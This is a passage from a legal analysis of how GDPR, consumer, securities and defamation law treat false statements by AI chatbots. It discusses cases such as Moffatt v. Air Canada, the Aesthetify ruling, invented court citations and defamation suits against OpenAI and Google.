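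OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but noyb argues that a company that publishes false personal data cannot use a disclaimer to avoid the accuracy principle. One counterargument is that the GDPR judges accuracy by the purpose of the processing. The UK's data protection regulator has accepted that a model for creative writing need not be as accurate as one that people use for facts. This would be a weak defence for OpenAI, because Holmen asked a factual question and ChatGPT gave a factual-sounding answer.

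OpenAI responded that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT and that it had since added web search, which improves accuracy. noyb acknowledged that ChatGPT had stopped calling Holmen a murderer but objected that the false information might remain in the model. It is unclear whether any authority has ruled on the complaint.

Even if noyb is right that OpenAI broke the GDPR's accuracy principle, OpenAI would not necessarily have had an incident to report. Article 33 requires an organization to notify the authority of a "personal data breach" within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The law defines such a breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. ChatGPT made up a crime without any such breach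 of security.

The result changes if an AI system damages or reveals real records. If a fault in access controls led a hospital's AI assistant to attach one patient's diagnosis to another patient's file, the hospital could have both an unauthorised disclosure and an accidental alteration. It would have to notify the authority within 72 hours unless a risk to the patients was unlikely, and tell the patients if the risk was high. An AI system that discloses accurate information to the wrong person is therefore more likely to trigger a report under Article 33 than one that gives everyone false information.

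The EU may soon narrow this duty. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting notification to breaches likely to create a high risk. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that member states agreed their own position on 21 October 2026. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that they also want longer deadlines and a review of which breaches organizations must notify, but that no obligation has changed yet. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the Council would keep the current definition of personal data. The proposed changes to breach notification should therefore not affect complaints like Holmen's.

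### Consumer law: whether the answer would change a decision

Consumer law sets a low threshold for treating a false statement as misleading, but it normally doesn't require the business to report one. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a misleading practice is one that contains false information or is otherwise likely to deceive the average consumer. In either case, it must also be likely to cause that consumer to make a different "transactional decision", such as whether to buy something or to exercise a contractual right after buying it. UK law has a similar test.

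The customer with the £80 coat was deciding when to exercise her right to return it. Telling customers they have 60 days when they have 30 would plainly affect when the average customer posts the parcel. If the chatbot had told her that the shop opened in 1987 instead of 1978, that would have been just as false, but few people would have shopped differently because of it.

The EU's Court of Justice decided a very similar case in 2015. A Hungarian customer wanted to cancel his cable subscription, and the company, UPC, gave him the wrong date for the end of the period he had paid for. As a result, he paid twice for some weeks. The Court held that one false statement to one consumer can be a misleading practice, even if the company made an honest mistake, the cost was small, and the consumer could have found the right date himself. A person made UPC's error, but the same reasoning would apply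 to a chatbot, and a German court has already applied unfair competition law to one.

The American test is similar. The Federal Trade Commission considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and material if it is likely to affect their choice or conduct regarding a product. Under both tests, a regulator can act on a likely effect without first finding somebody who lost money. If a chatbot gives a wrong deadline and a shop assistant corrects it in time, the error can still be unlawful, even though an incident database would record it only as a near miss. The business may have to stop the practice, correct the information or pay, but it has no general duty to tell the authority what its chatbot said.

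### Securities law: whether an investor would care

American securities law also uses materiality, but defines it from an investor's point of view. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. The fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. The Court later applied the same test to buying and selling shares.

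A wrong refund date that costs a retailer £80 is material to the customer but not to the retailer's investors. If the same error obliges the retailer to pay out a tenth of its annual profit, it is probably material to both.

Listed companies use Form 8-K to announce certain important events between their regular reports. Under a 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule, a company must disclose a cybersecurity incident on this form within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. It must make that decision without unreasonable delay.

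A false output is rarely a cybersecurity incident in this sense. The rule covers an "unauthorized occurrence" on or through a company's information systems that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information in them. When a company's own chatbot makes something up, nobody has gained unauthorised access. It can be an incident if an outsider changes the chatbot's instructions or source documents, as under DORA, but the company has to file only if the incident is material.

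An error can matter to investors without being a cybersecurity incident. In February 2023 a Google advertisement showed its Bard chatbot wrongly crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell nearly 8% that day, cutting its market value by about $100 billion. The error was trivial, but some investors apparently took it as evidence that Google was behind in AI. Google also held a presentation that day that disappointed many viewers, so the error was probably not the only cause of the fall.

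American companies can stay silent about a material fact unless a specific rule requires disclosure or silence would make something they have already said misleading. Suppose a lender's AI system overstates borrowers' creditworthiness for a year. The lender has the same disclosure duties as if an accountant had made the mistake. It may have to discuss the expected losses in its next quarterly report. If it finds that investors can no longer rely on its published accounts, it must say so on Form 8-K within four business days.

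Near misses can be material too. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and magnitude. If the lender corrects the system before making any loans, investors probably don't need to know. They might need to know if the fault leaves a substantial chance of a very large loss.

### The tests compared

The table shows how each regime would treat a false output. Only the regimes in the first four rows and the cybersecurity row impose a duty to notify an authority or the market of a particular kind of incident.

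| Regime | Trigger | Number | Clock | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | ICT-related incident that affects critical services | Usually two of six thresholds, such as 10% of clients or €100,000 | 4 hours from classification, and normally 24 hours from awareness | Voluntary notice of significant cyber threats |
| EU medical devices | Incident that led, or might lead, to death or serious harm to health | None for one serious incident; a significant increase for trend reports | 2, 10 or 15 days | Included if serious harm might have followed |
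| FDA device reports (manufacturers) | Possible contribution to death or serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurs | None | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days in urgent cases | Included if the malfunction would be likely to cause serious harm |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Breach of security affecting personal data | None; exempt if a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours from awareness | Excluded unless a breach has occurred |
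| EU consumer law | False or deceptive practice likely to change the average consumer's decision | None; one consumer can be enough | No general duty to report | A likely effect is enough for liability |
| Form 8-K, cybersecurity item | Material unauthorised occurrence on a company's systems | None; reasonable-investor test | 4 business days from deciding it is material | Possible if information was in jeopardy and the event is material |
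| Other US securities disclosure | Material fact that a specific rule covers, or that makes an earlier statement misleading | None; reasonable-investor test | Depends on the rule | Possible, depending on probability and magnitude |

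## Court rulings on businesses and professionals that relied on AI

Consumer law can make a business liable for a chatbot's false answer without requiring the business to report it to any authority, and the few rulings so far fit that pattern. A Canadian tribunal and a German court each held that a business is responsible for what the chatbot on its own website tells customers. Judges have been equally strict with lawyers who cite cases that an AI system invented. No AI incident law required a report in any of these disputes, but lawyers have an older duty to correct false statements they have made to a court, which works much like a duty to report.

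### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, discounts for people travelling because a close relative has died. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not give the discount to people who asked after their trip.

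Moffatt bought tickets there and back at the normal price and applied for the discount six days after the conversation. The airline refused. In February 2023 Moffatt sent it a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and three days later an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The employee pointed to the link and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline still would not pay the difference.

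Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided the dispute for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Moffatt had no lawyer and had not named a legal basis for the claim, so Rivers treated it as one for negligent misrepresentation. That has five elements:

| What Moffatt had to prove | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care | It did, because it was selling a service to a consumer |
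| Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own policy page |
| It made the statement negligently | It had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | A customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare |

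The airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers wrote that this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". People usually attribute the "separate legal entity" wording to the airline, but it is the tribunal's. Rivers held that the chatbot is part of the website and that the airline is responsible for everything on its website. The airline's argument would be odd even if it covered only human employees, since companies regularly answer for what their employees tell customers.

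The airline's argument about the link was stronger, because a customer who clicked on it would have found the right answer within a minute. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another, or why they should trust the policy page more than the chatbot. His reasoning suits a chatbot that gives a definite instruction, as this one did. Moffatt would have had a much weaker case if the chatbot had said only that discounts existed and that the linked page gave the conditions.

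Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy. The decision therefore leaves open whether a clearly worded term could protect a business from its chatbot's mistakes.

An employee had told Moffatt by phone that the bereavement fare was about C$380 each way. Rivers added taxes and charges to that figure and awarded the difference from the price Moffatt had paid, plus interest and tribunal fees:

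C$650.88 + C$36.14 + C$125 = C$812.02

Rivers made two C$10 errors in adding up the fares, both in the airline's favour. By his own figures, the damages should have been C$670.88. He did not deduct a C$200 coupon that the airline had offered, because Moffatt had not accepted it.

### How far a small-claims decision reaches

Lawyers around the world have cited Moffatt, but it has little formal authority. It is not a court decision, as Business Law Today notes, and Pinsent Masons' *Air Canada chatbot case highlights AI liability risks* says its effect is confined to that case. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. Rivers decided it from written submissions, without a hearing, and an employee argued the airline's side.

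The tribunal also learned nothing about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may well have been following a script written incorrectly by the airline or a supplier. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools, and the step may be even smaller if the chatbot was scripted.

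Rivers found the airline negligent because it had not taken reasonable care, but he did not describe what care would have been enough. He did not ask whether the airline had tested the chatbot or how often the chatbot was wrong. Moffatt therefore does not settle whether a company would be liable if it tested its chatbot thoroughly and the chatbot still gave an occasional false answer.

### The Aesthetify ruling

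The German case certainly concerned an AI chatbot, and the court examined the company's defences at length. The company, Aesthetify, offers beauty treatments such as Botox near Dortmund. Two doctors, known publicly as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, run it. On 3 April 2025 somebody asked the chatbot on its website about their qualifications. The chatbot replied that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. In reply to two further questions, it called them specialists in aesthetic medicine, and then specialists in aesthetic treatments. It ended every answer by offering an appointment.

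Neither doctor had completed any specialist training, and the last two titles do not exist in Germany. A week later a consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sent the company a warning letter. According to the judgment, which the association has published, Aesthetify switched the chatbot off immediately. Before using it again, the company had it instructed to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the German word for a specialist, and added a filter that removed the word from its answers. It admitted the error, calling it a regrettable technical oversight, but refused to pay €260 for the letter or sign an undertaking that would have made it pay a penalty for any repetition.

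The association sued under Germany's law against unfair competition, which bans misleading statements about a business's qualifications if they could change a consumer's decision. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that such claims start in a higher regional court, so the Higher Regional Court of Hamm was the first court to hear the case. On 12 May 2026 the court ruled for the association on every point. It banned the three descriptions, threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach and ordered Aesthetify to pay the €260.

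Aesthetify had argued that the answers were not its own conduct because the chatbot worked autonomously and no human had decided its answers. The judges replied that a business can act through software. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had reached the same conclusion in 2021 about a program that drafted contracts from customers' answers. The judges in Aesthetify's case acknowledged that this program assembled passages people had written in advance, and that a chatbot may not work that way. They thought the difference was irrelevant because in both cases the business chose to run the software and no human took part in producing the individual output.

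The judges also relied on the fact that Aesthetify had stopped the false answers easily once it tried, which showed that it had enough control over the chatbot. Some companies may be uncomfortable with that reasoning because it treats a quick correction as evidence of responsibility. But leaving the chatbot uncorrected would hardly have helped Aesthetify, because each further false answer could have led to another claim.

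The company's other main defence was that it should be treated like an online marketplace. Under German law, a marketplace operator is liable for a seller's unfair practices only if the operator has neglected a duty to check or prevent them. The judges held that this rule concerns breaches by third parties and that a chatbot is not a third party. They added that Aesthetify would have lost even under that rule, because a careful business would have expected patients considering cosmetic procedures to ask whether the doctor is a specialist, and would have tested the chatbot's answer before launch.

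Aesthetify also argued, unsuccessfully, that another firm had built the chatbot and trained it only on Aesthetify's own web pages, which contained no false claims about the two doctors. The judges did not need to decide whether this was true, because the unfair competition law makes a business responsible for the contractors it uses. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the company would be responsible even if the chatbot had contained only correct data.

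Finally, Aesthetify said that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles. The judges saw no basis for assuming this. They wrote that many people trust a computer's answer more because they think machines make fewer errors than humans, and that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot it expected patients to distrust. The judges cited no survey. Their view of patients is reasonable for 2025, but another court could take a different view as people become more used to chatbots' errors.

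The judges declined to rule on whether a business is responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a loaded question, because the questions to the chatbot in this case were neutral.

They also gave Aesthetify permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the legal questions were new. CMS listed the judgment as not yet final in June 2026. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the case as still on appeal, but it is unclear whether Aesthetify has filed one.

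DLA Piper reads the two cases as a sign that courts are in effect holding companies strictly liable for their chatbots' statements, even if the companies were careful. That reading is close to right for Hamm, because a German court can order a business to stop a misleading practice without finding it at fault. It overstates Moffatt, where negligence was formally part of the claim, although Rivers inferred it from little more than the wrong answer. The remedies also differed, with Moffatt receiving money for a loss and the German association winning a ban without naming any patient who had believed the chatbot.

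### Whether the two companies had to notify anyone

Canada's proposed reporting law never passed, so there was no public authority for Air Canada to notify. Even under that bill, which covered material harm from "high-impact" AI systems, a passenger's loss of C$650 probably would not have required a report.

The airline did record the error internally. Rivers mentions no attempt to find other passengers who had received the same answer, and he did not need to, because Moffatt's was the only claim before him. The decision would have read the same if the chatbot had misinformed several hundred grieving passengers.

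Aesthetify did not have to report anything either. Article 73 of the AI Act did not yet apply and does not normally cover customer service chatbots. There had been no security breach to report under the GDPR. The chatbot was also not a medical device, since it described doctors and booked appointments but did not diagnose anyone.

The OECD's news monitor still recorded the case. Its entry, *German Court Holds Doctors Liable for AI Chatbot's False Medical Claims* (2026), lists misled consumers and an unlawful business practice as reasons for including it.

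A reporting duty might have helped here, even though the association found the false titles by itself and the company switched off the chatbot as soon as it received the letter. The discovery depended on somebody asking the right question and saving the answers. The clinic had apparently not noticed the error before the letter arrived, and no law required it to look for patients who had booked because of a false title.

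### Lawyers who file invented citations

Responsibility for false AI output is easier to attribute when professionals pass it on, because they put their own names on it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Judge Kevin Castel sanctioned them, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). He fined them $5,000 and made them write to each real judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion.

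The French researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of such cases. According to Vaquill AI (2026), it listed 2,184 on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reported an increase from 149 to 690 between June and December 2025, an average of just under three a day. From then until October 2026, the average was about five a day.

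These figures count decisions, not invented citations. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a case only if a court or tribunal has found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. He also includes a few cases in which AI use was alleged and he judged the case worth including. If the other side spots a fake case and the lawyer withdraws it before the judge comments, the database will normally miss the incident. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the rise, because better detection should also have turned up more cases from 2023 and 2024. That is a good argument that better searching of old decisions isn't the cause, but it does not rule out that judges have become more suspicious of new filings.

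More people are also using the tools. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Specialist products reduce the risk but don't remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which legal research systems that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

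Most of the recorded cases involve people representing themselves, but experienced lawyers make the same mistake. guestposter (2026), in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*, quotes a Guardian report about a senior British prosecutor who cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the citation came from an AI answer to an internet search. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". In the United States, Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge removed a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case over fictitious citations in three filings and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

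No judge in these cases let the lawyer shift the blame to the software, and none of the cases involved AI incident laws. The EU's list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps judges research and interpret the law, but not AI that helps lawyers do the same research for clients. A citation invented by a law firm's AI tool would therefore fall outside Article 73, even if the client lost the case because of it.

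### The duty to correct the court record

Lawyers nevertheless have to report some false outputs under professional rules that long predate language models. American states base their rules on a model from the American Bar Association. Its Rule 3.3 forbids lawyers to knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court and requires them to correct a false statement of material fact or law they have already made.

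Suppose a lawyer files a brief and later discovers that a chatbot invented one of the cases in it. She did not knowingly mislead anyone by filing it, because she thought the case was real, but she now has to tell the court if the case matters to her argument.

The duty applies regardless of the size of the harm. It is the same in a dispute over a $100 coat as in a billion-dollar bankruptcy, even if the judge has not yet opened the brief. Materiality still matters, but it depends on the statement's importance to the case, not on how much money anyone has lost. The rule sets no specific number of days. The duty lasts until the proceedings end, and it overrides the lawyer's duty to keep a client's information confidential.

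Courts can manage without a harm threshold because each correction goes to a judge who is already handling the case and can act on it immediately. A financial supervisor or the AI Office would need a threshold, because otherwise it would have to sort through thousands of corrections to find the few that matter.

A correction has to deal with the false claim. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case from November 2026 in which a lawyer removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but kept the false statements of law that they had supported. The new version would still have misled readers about the law. A shop would make the same mistake if it deleted a chatbot's invented quotation of its returns policy but still wrongly told customers that they had 60 days.

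Lawyers have an incentive to admit mistakes early. The two lawyers in *Mata* stood by the fake cases after their opponents and the judge had questioned them, and Castel wrote that things would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem sooner. But a lawyer who corrects the record can still face a sanction for the original filing, unlike a pilot who reports a mistake to NASA under its confidential scheme.

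The duty to correct a false statement begins only when the lawyer knows it was false, so AI errors may go undiscovered if the lawyer never checks. Courts have responded by requiring checks before filing. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to one state's rules that requires filings to include a verification that the authorities they cite exist. Federal Rule 11 already requires anyone who signs a filing to certify, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims.

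The professional duty also doesn't bind people who represent themselves, who account for most of the cases in Charlotin's database. Rule 11 applies to the filings they sign in federal court, but many of them can't easily check whether a citation is real, and they haven't been trained to.

The correction also goes into the file of a single case. The company that made the research tool does not receive it, and no regulator combines it with similar ones. Model Rule 8.3 comes closer to a duty to notify an authority. It requires lawyers to inform the body that disciplines lawyers when they know that another lawyer has broken the rules in a way that raises a substantial question about that lawyer's honesty or fitness. A careless citation that its author promptly withdraws would seldom reach that level, but an invented case that a lawyer kept defending might. Even then, the report would be about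 the lawyer, not the AI system.

### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

Consultants can pass on the same kind of fabrication with no court to correct it. In 2025, for a fee of about A$439,000, Deloitte gave an Australian government department a report on the system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Cole recounts in *Classroom Edition 4* that the report attributed words to a Federal Court judge that she had never written, and misspelled her name. It also cited academic papers that nobody had published.

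Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the false references and alerted the press. Deloitte then corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model in the work, and repaid the final instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

That last point makes the harm hard to describe. If the recommendations were sound, the department lost little by relying on them, although it had paid for research that was partly fictional. A reader who wanted to know whether the penalties were lawful had more reason to complain, because a judge's statements about the law bear directly on that question. A lawyer who had put the same quotation in a brief would have had to correct it if it was material, even if the client's argument survived without it.

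Deloitte had sold the report under its own name, and nobody seems to have doubted that it was responsible. It settled the matter with its client, so no court ruled on it. Deloitte also didn't have to notify an authority, because Australia had no general duty to report AI incidents. The department was a public body, but it received the correction as a dissatisfied customer, not as a regulator.

Other large firms have had similar trouble. According to Cole, EY withdrew a report in May 2026 after 16 of its 27 citations proved to be fabricated, misattributed or broken. KPMG withdrew one the following month, when an outside analysis could confirm only 5 of its 45 citations. Both reports were public, so outsiders could check them, which they can't do with a consultant's confidential advice to a private client.

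### What so few cases leave unsettled

Rulings such as Moffatt and Hamm cover only some disputes, so they do not show that businesses always lose. Companies tend to settle the claims they expect to lose and the ones too small to fight over, and settled claims produce no ruling. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a business whose chatbot invented a discount code for a customer placing a large order. The owner refunded the deposit, cancelled the order and explained that the code was not valid. The refund kept the dispute out of court, where a judge might have asked whether the chatbot had "apparent authority", meaning whether the business had led the customer to believe that the chatbot could offer discounts.

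The two chatbot cases were also unusually easy to decide. Both businesses admitted that the answers were wrong, the customers' questions were straightforward, and there was a record of each conversation. In a harder case, the parties might disagree about what the chatbot had said, or the customer might have manipulated the chatbot into making the offer. DLA Piper had found no similar American decision by June 2026. In California, a 2025 law, AB 316, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation or foreseeability.

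Neither ruling divided the cost between a business and its suppliers. Aesthetify's contractor was not a party to the case, and nobody in Moffatt identified who had built the airline's chatbot. Pinsent Masons expects some businesses to be able to recover their losses from the supplier of a faulty tool, and expects attribution to become more complicated when several companies are involved. A customer may therefore know whom to sue before the companies involved have agreed on who will bear the loss.

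The judgments are also weak evidence about reporting duties. Neither mentions a duty to notify an authority, but the rulings probably would not have revealed a breach of one, because a passenger who wants a refund has no reason to raise it and a tribunal decides only the claim in front of it. The conclusion that no such duty applied comes from the reporting laws themselves.

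## Court rulings on AI developers sued over false statements

Moffatt and the consumer association that sued Aesthetify both took action over what a company's chatbot told its customers. A false answer can also harm somebody who never used the chatbot, such as Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT described as a murderer. Such people have mostly sued the AI system's developer, usually for defamation. OpenAI won such a case in Georgia in 2025, and Google lost one in Munich in 2026. Two more American cases against Google have so far produced only preliminary rulings.

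### What a claimant has to prove

American states define defamation differently, but a claimant generally has to show that the defendant published a false statement of fact that would damage the claimant's reputation, that the defendant was at fault, and that the statement caused damage. Publishing a statement only means communicating it to at least one other person. Some states presume damage from sufficiently grave accusations, such as that the claimant committed a crime.

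The level of fault a claimant must prove depends on who the claimant is. A private person usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable publisher would. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

Fault is hard to establish when no person wrote the false statement. If a newspaper falsely calls someone a thief, a court can ask what the reporter knew and whether an editor checked. Nobody at OpenAI or Google reads a chatbot's answer before the user does. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) explained that a claimant must still show actual malice in the particular people responsible for the publication, because the company as a whole has no state of mind. The claimant therefore has to show fault in what people did before the chatbot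 answered, such as releasing or testing the model, or afterward, such as ignoring a complaint.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 Fred Riehl, a journalist who covers guns, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed against Washington state's attorney general. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) recounts that ChatGPT summarised the complaint correctly when he pasted in parts of it. When he then gave it a link to the complaint, it replied that it could not open links, but it produced a summary after he tried several more times. According to this summary, Mark Walters was the foundation's treasurer and the lawsuit accused him of embezzling its money.

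Walters is a radio host, and the real lawsuit had nothing to do with embezzlement. When Riehl asked for the full complaint, ChatGPT made one up, including the case number, according to Walters's court papers posted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and already had the real complaint. He established within an hour and a half that the accusation was false.

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial, on three grounds. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as a statement of fact. OpenAI had told the court that a notice directly below the text box warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Riehl had also received replies from ChatGPT that it could not open the link and that its training data ended before the lawsuit began. He knew from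 experience that ChatGPT produced fabricated information, and he did not believe this answer for long.

That ground is narrower than a rule that warnings protect developers. A reader with no connection to the foundation would have seen the same notice but would not have had the real complaint to compare with the output. The judge did not have to decide what such a reader would have believed.

Cason's second ground was that Walters had not shown fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released a product it knew would invent facts. Cason answered that this would be strict liability, since a developer would be liable for every error however hard it had worked to prevent them. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently, and he did not challenge OpenAI's expert, who testified that the company led the industry in reducing errors. He therefore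 could not prove negligence, let alone actual malice, which he had to prove as a public figure.

*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out a problem with judging developers by industry practice. OpenAI is large enough to more or less set the standard courts would apply to it, while a smaller developer might struggle to meet that standard.

The third ground was that Walters admitted he had suffered no damage. He could not claim punitive damages either, because Georgia law requires a claimant to ask for a correction first and he had not.

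Goldman writes on his blog that the case is too weak to offer much guidance for stronger ones. A private claimant who lost business and whose customers believed the false statement would avoid most of the problems that defeated Walters's claim.

### Wolf River Electric

In late 2024, sales staff at Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer in Minnesota, noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. Former customers said they had learned from Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. No government had ever sued the company. Wolf River sued Google in a Minnesota state court in March 2025.

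A company suing Google for libel alleges in its complaint that AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, cited several sources for a claim about a lawsuit, but none of them mentioned one. The company also alleges that a customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after its chief executive had told them the claims were false. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers the case much stronger than earlier ones, because the company does not appear to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of financial loss.

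Wolf River first put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at between $110 million and $210 million. It will have to show how many customers left because of the summaries rather than for ordinary reasons, such as price.

The only notable ruling so far was about which court should hear Wolf River's defamation suit against Google. Google had 30 days to ask for a move to federal court after learning that more than $75,000 was at stake. It received Wolf River's letter with the $24.7 million figure on 14 March 2025 but didn't ask until 9 June, 87 days later. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to the Minnesota court, which still has to decide whether Google defamed the company.

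### Starbuck v. Google

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck has a harder standard to meet, because both sides accept for now that he is a public figure. But he complained to Google repeatedly before he sued. In December 2023 he found that Bard, then Google's chatbot, was linking him to a white supremacist and would argue for his execution if asked. He posted about it on X, tagged Google's chief executive and asked for a correction. A Google employee contacted him that day. Two months later she wrote that she had tried and failed to help and had submitted her resignation.

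Google's legal department received further letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. He is suing over 22 statements that he says Google's AI produced between 14 August and 17 October. They include claims that he raped a minor, abused an ex-wife who does not exist, and pleaded guilty after a shooting.

Starbuck is seeking $15 million from Google. A Google spokesperson replied that the claims mostly concerned hallucinations in Bard "that we addressed in 2023", according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. That reply is difficult to reconcile with the dates of the 22 statements.

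On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss Starbuck's case against Google. At this stage, a Delaware judge must accept the plaintiff's allegations as true and decide only whether he could conceivably win. Google argued that Starbuck had not shown that anyone else received the statements. Adams pointed to two people who had approached Starbuck about false claims from Google's AI, and to an AI answer stating that 2,843,917 users had been given false information about him. That figure is poor evidence because a language model normally can't see other people's conversations and may well have invented it. Google made a similar objection, but Adams held that she could not reject the figure before either side had produced evidence.

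She took the same approach to another answer, in which the AI said that Google had deliberately engineered it to damage political opponents. A model's description of its own design is generated text like any other, so Starbuck will need better evidence, such as internal emails.

Google also relied on *Walters* and on its own warnings to users. Adams replied that the Georgia judge had ruled after seeing the evidence, while she had no evidence of which warnings Google displayed or who saw them. She added that Delaware law does not require the recipient to have believed the statement. The ruling lets Starbuck seek evidence from Google, but he could still lose. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes that *Walters* also survived a motion to dismiss before OpenAI won.

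The OECD's news monitor already lists the case as an incident or hazard. Its entry, *Google Faces Defamation Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Falsehoods* (2026), states as fact that Bard spread the accusations, though the judge had only assumed this. The entry carries the date of the ruling, so a researcher counting incidents by month could place harm from 2023 and 2025 in July 2026.

### Whether American platforms are immune

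None of these American rulings decided whether Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects AI developers. This 1996 law prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider", so people generally can't sue a social network over a user's post. Section 230 immunity was not among the three grounds in *Walters* or the three arguments Google made in its motion against Starbuck.

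The law does not protect a company from claims about information it helped create or develop. A chatbot composes its own sentences, which suggests its developer is at least partly responsible for creating them. A developer could argue that a search summary only condenses what others have written, much as a search engine displays an extract from a page.

Which argument is better may depend on where the falsehood came from. If a website had wrongly reported that the attorney general sued Wolf River and Google's summary repeated it, Google could plausibly say that someone else had provided the information. If no source contained the claim, as Wolf River alleges, it is hard to see who else could have provided it. A summary that combines two accurate reports about different companies into one false accusation falls between these two cases. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

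### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

A German court has considered a summary of that mixed kind. Verlagshaus24 is the online shop of a Munich publishing house. In January 2026, Google's search box suggested searching for the shop's name with the German word for "scam", and that search produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes". The summary said the shop was known for dubious practices, such as tricking people into subscriptions and changing its name to avoid being identified, and connected it to other companies. Its first source was a law firm's warning about one of those companies, but the warning did not mention the publishers.

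The publishing house and a subsidiary asked for an interim injunction, a temporary order made without a full trial. On 28 May the court, LG München I (2026), granted most of it. The judges held that the summary was Google's own statement and not a display of search results. The summary used its own words and structure to answer the question, list the signs of the supposed scam and advise readers what to do. More importantly, it made claims that none of the linked pages contained, and only Google could influence the algorithms that produced them.

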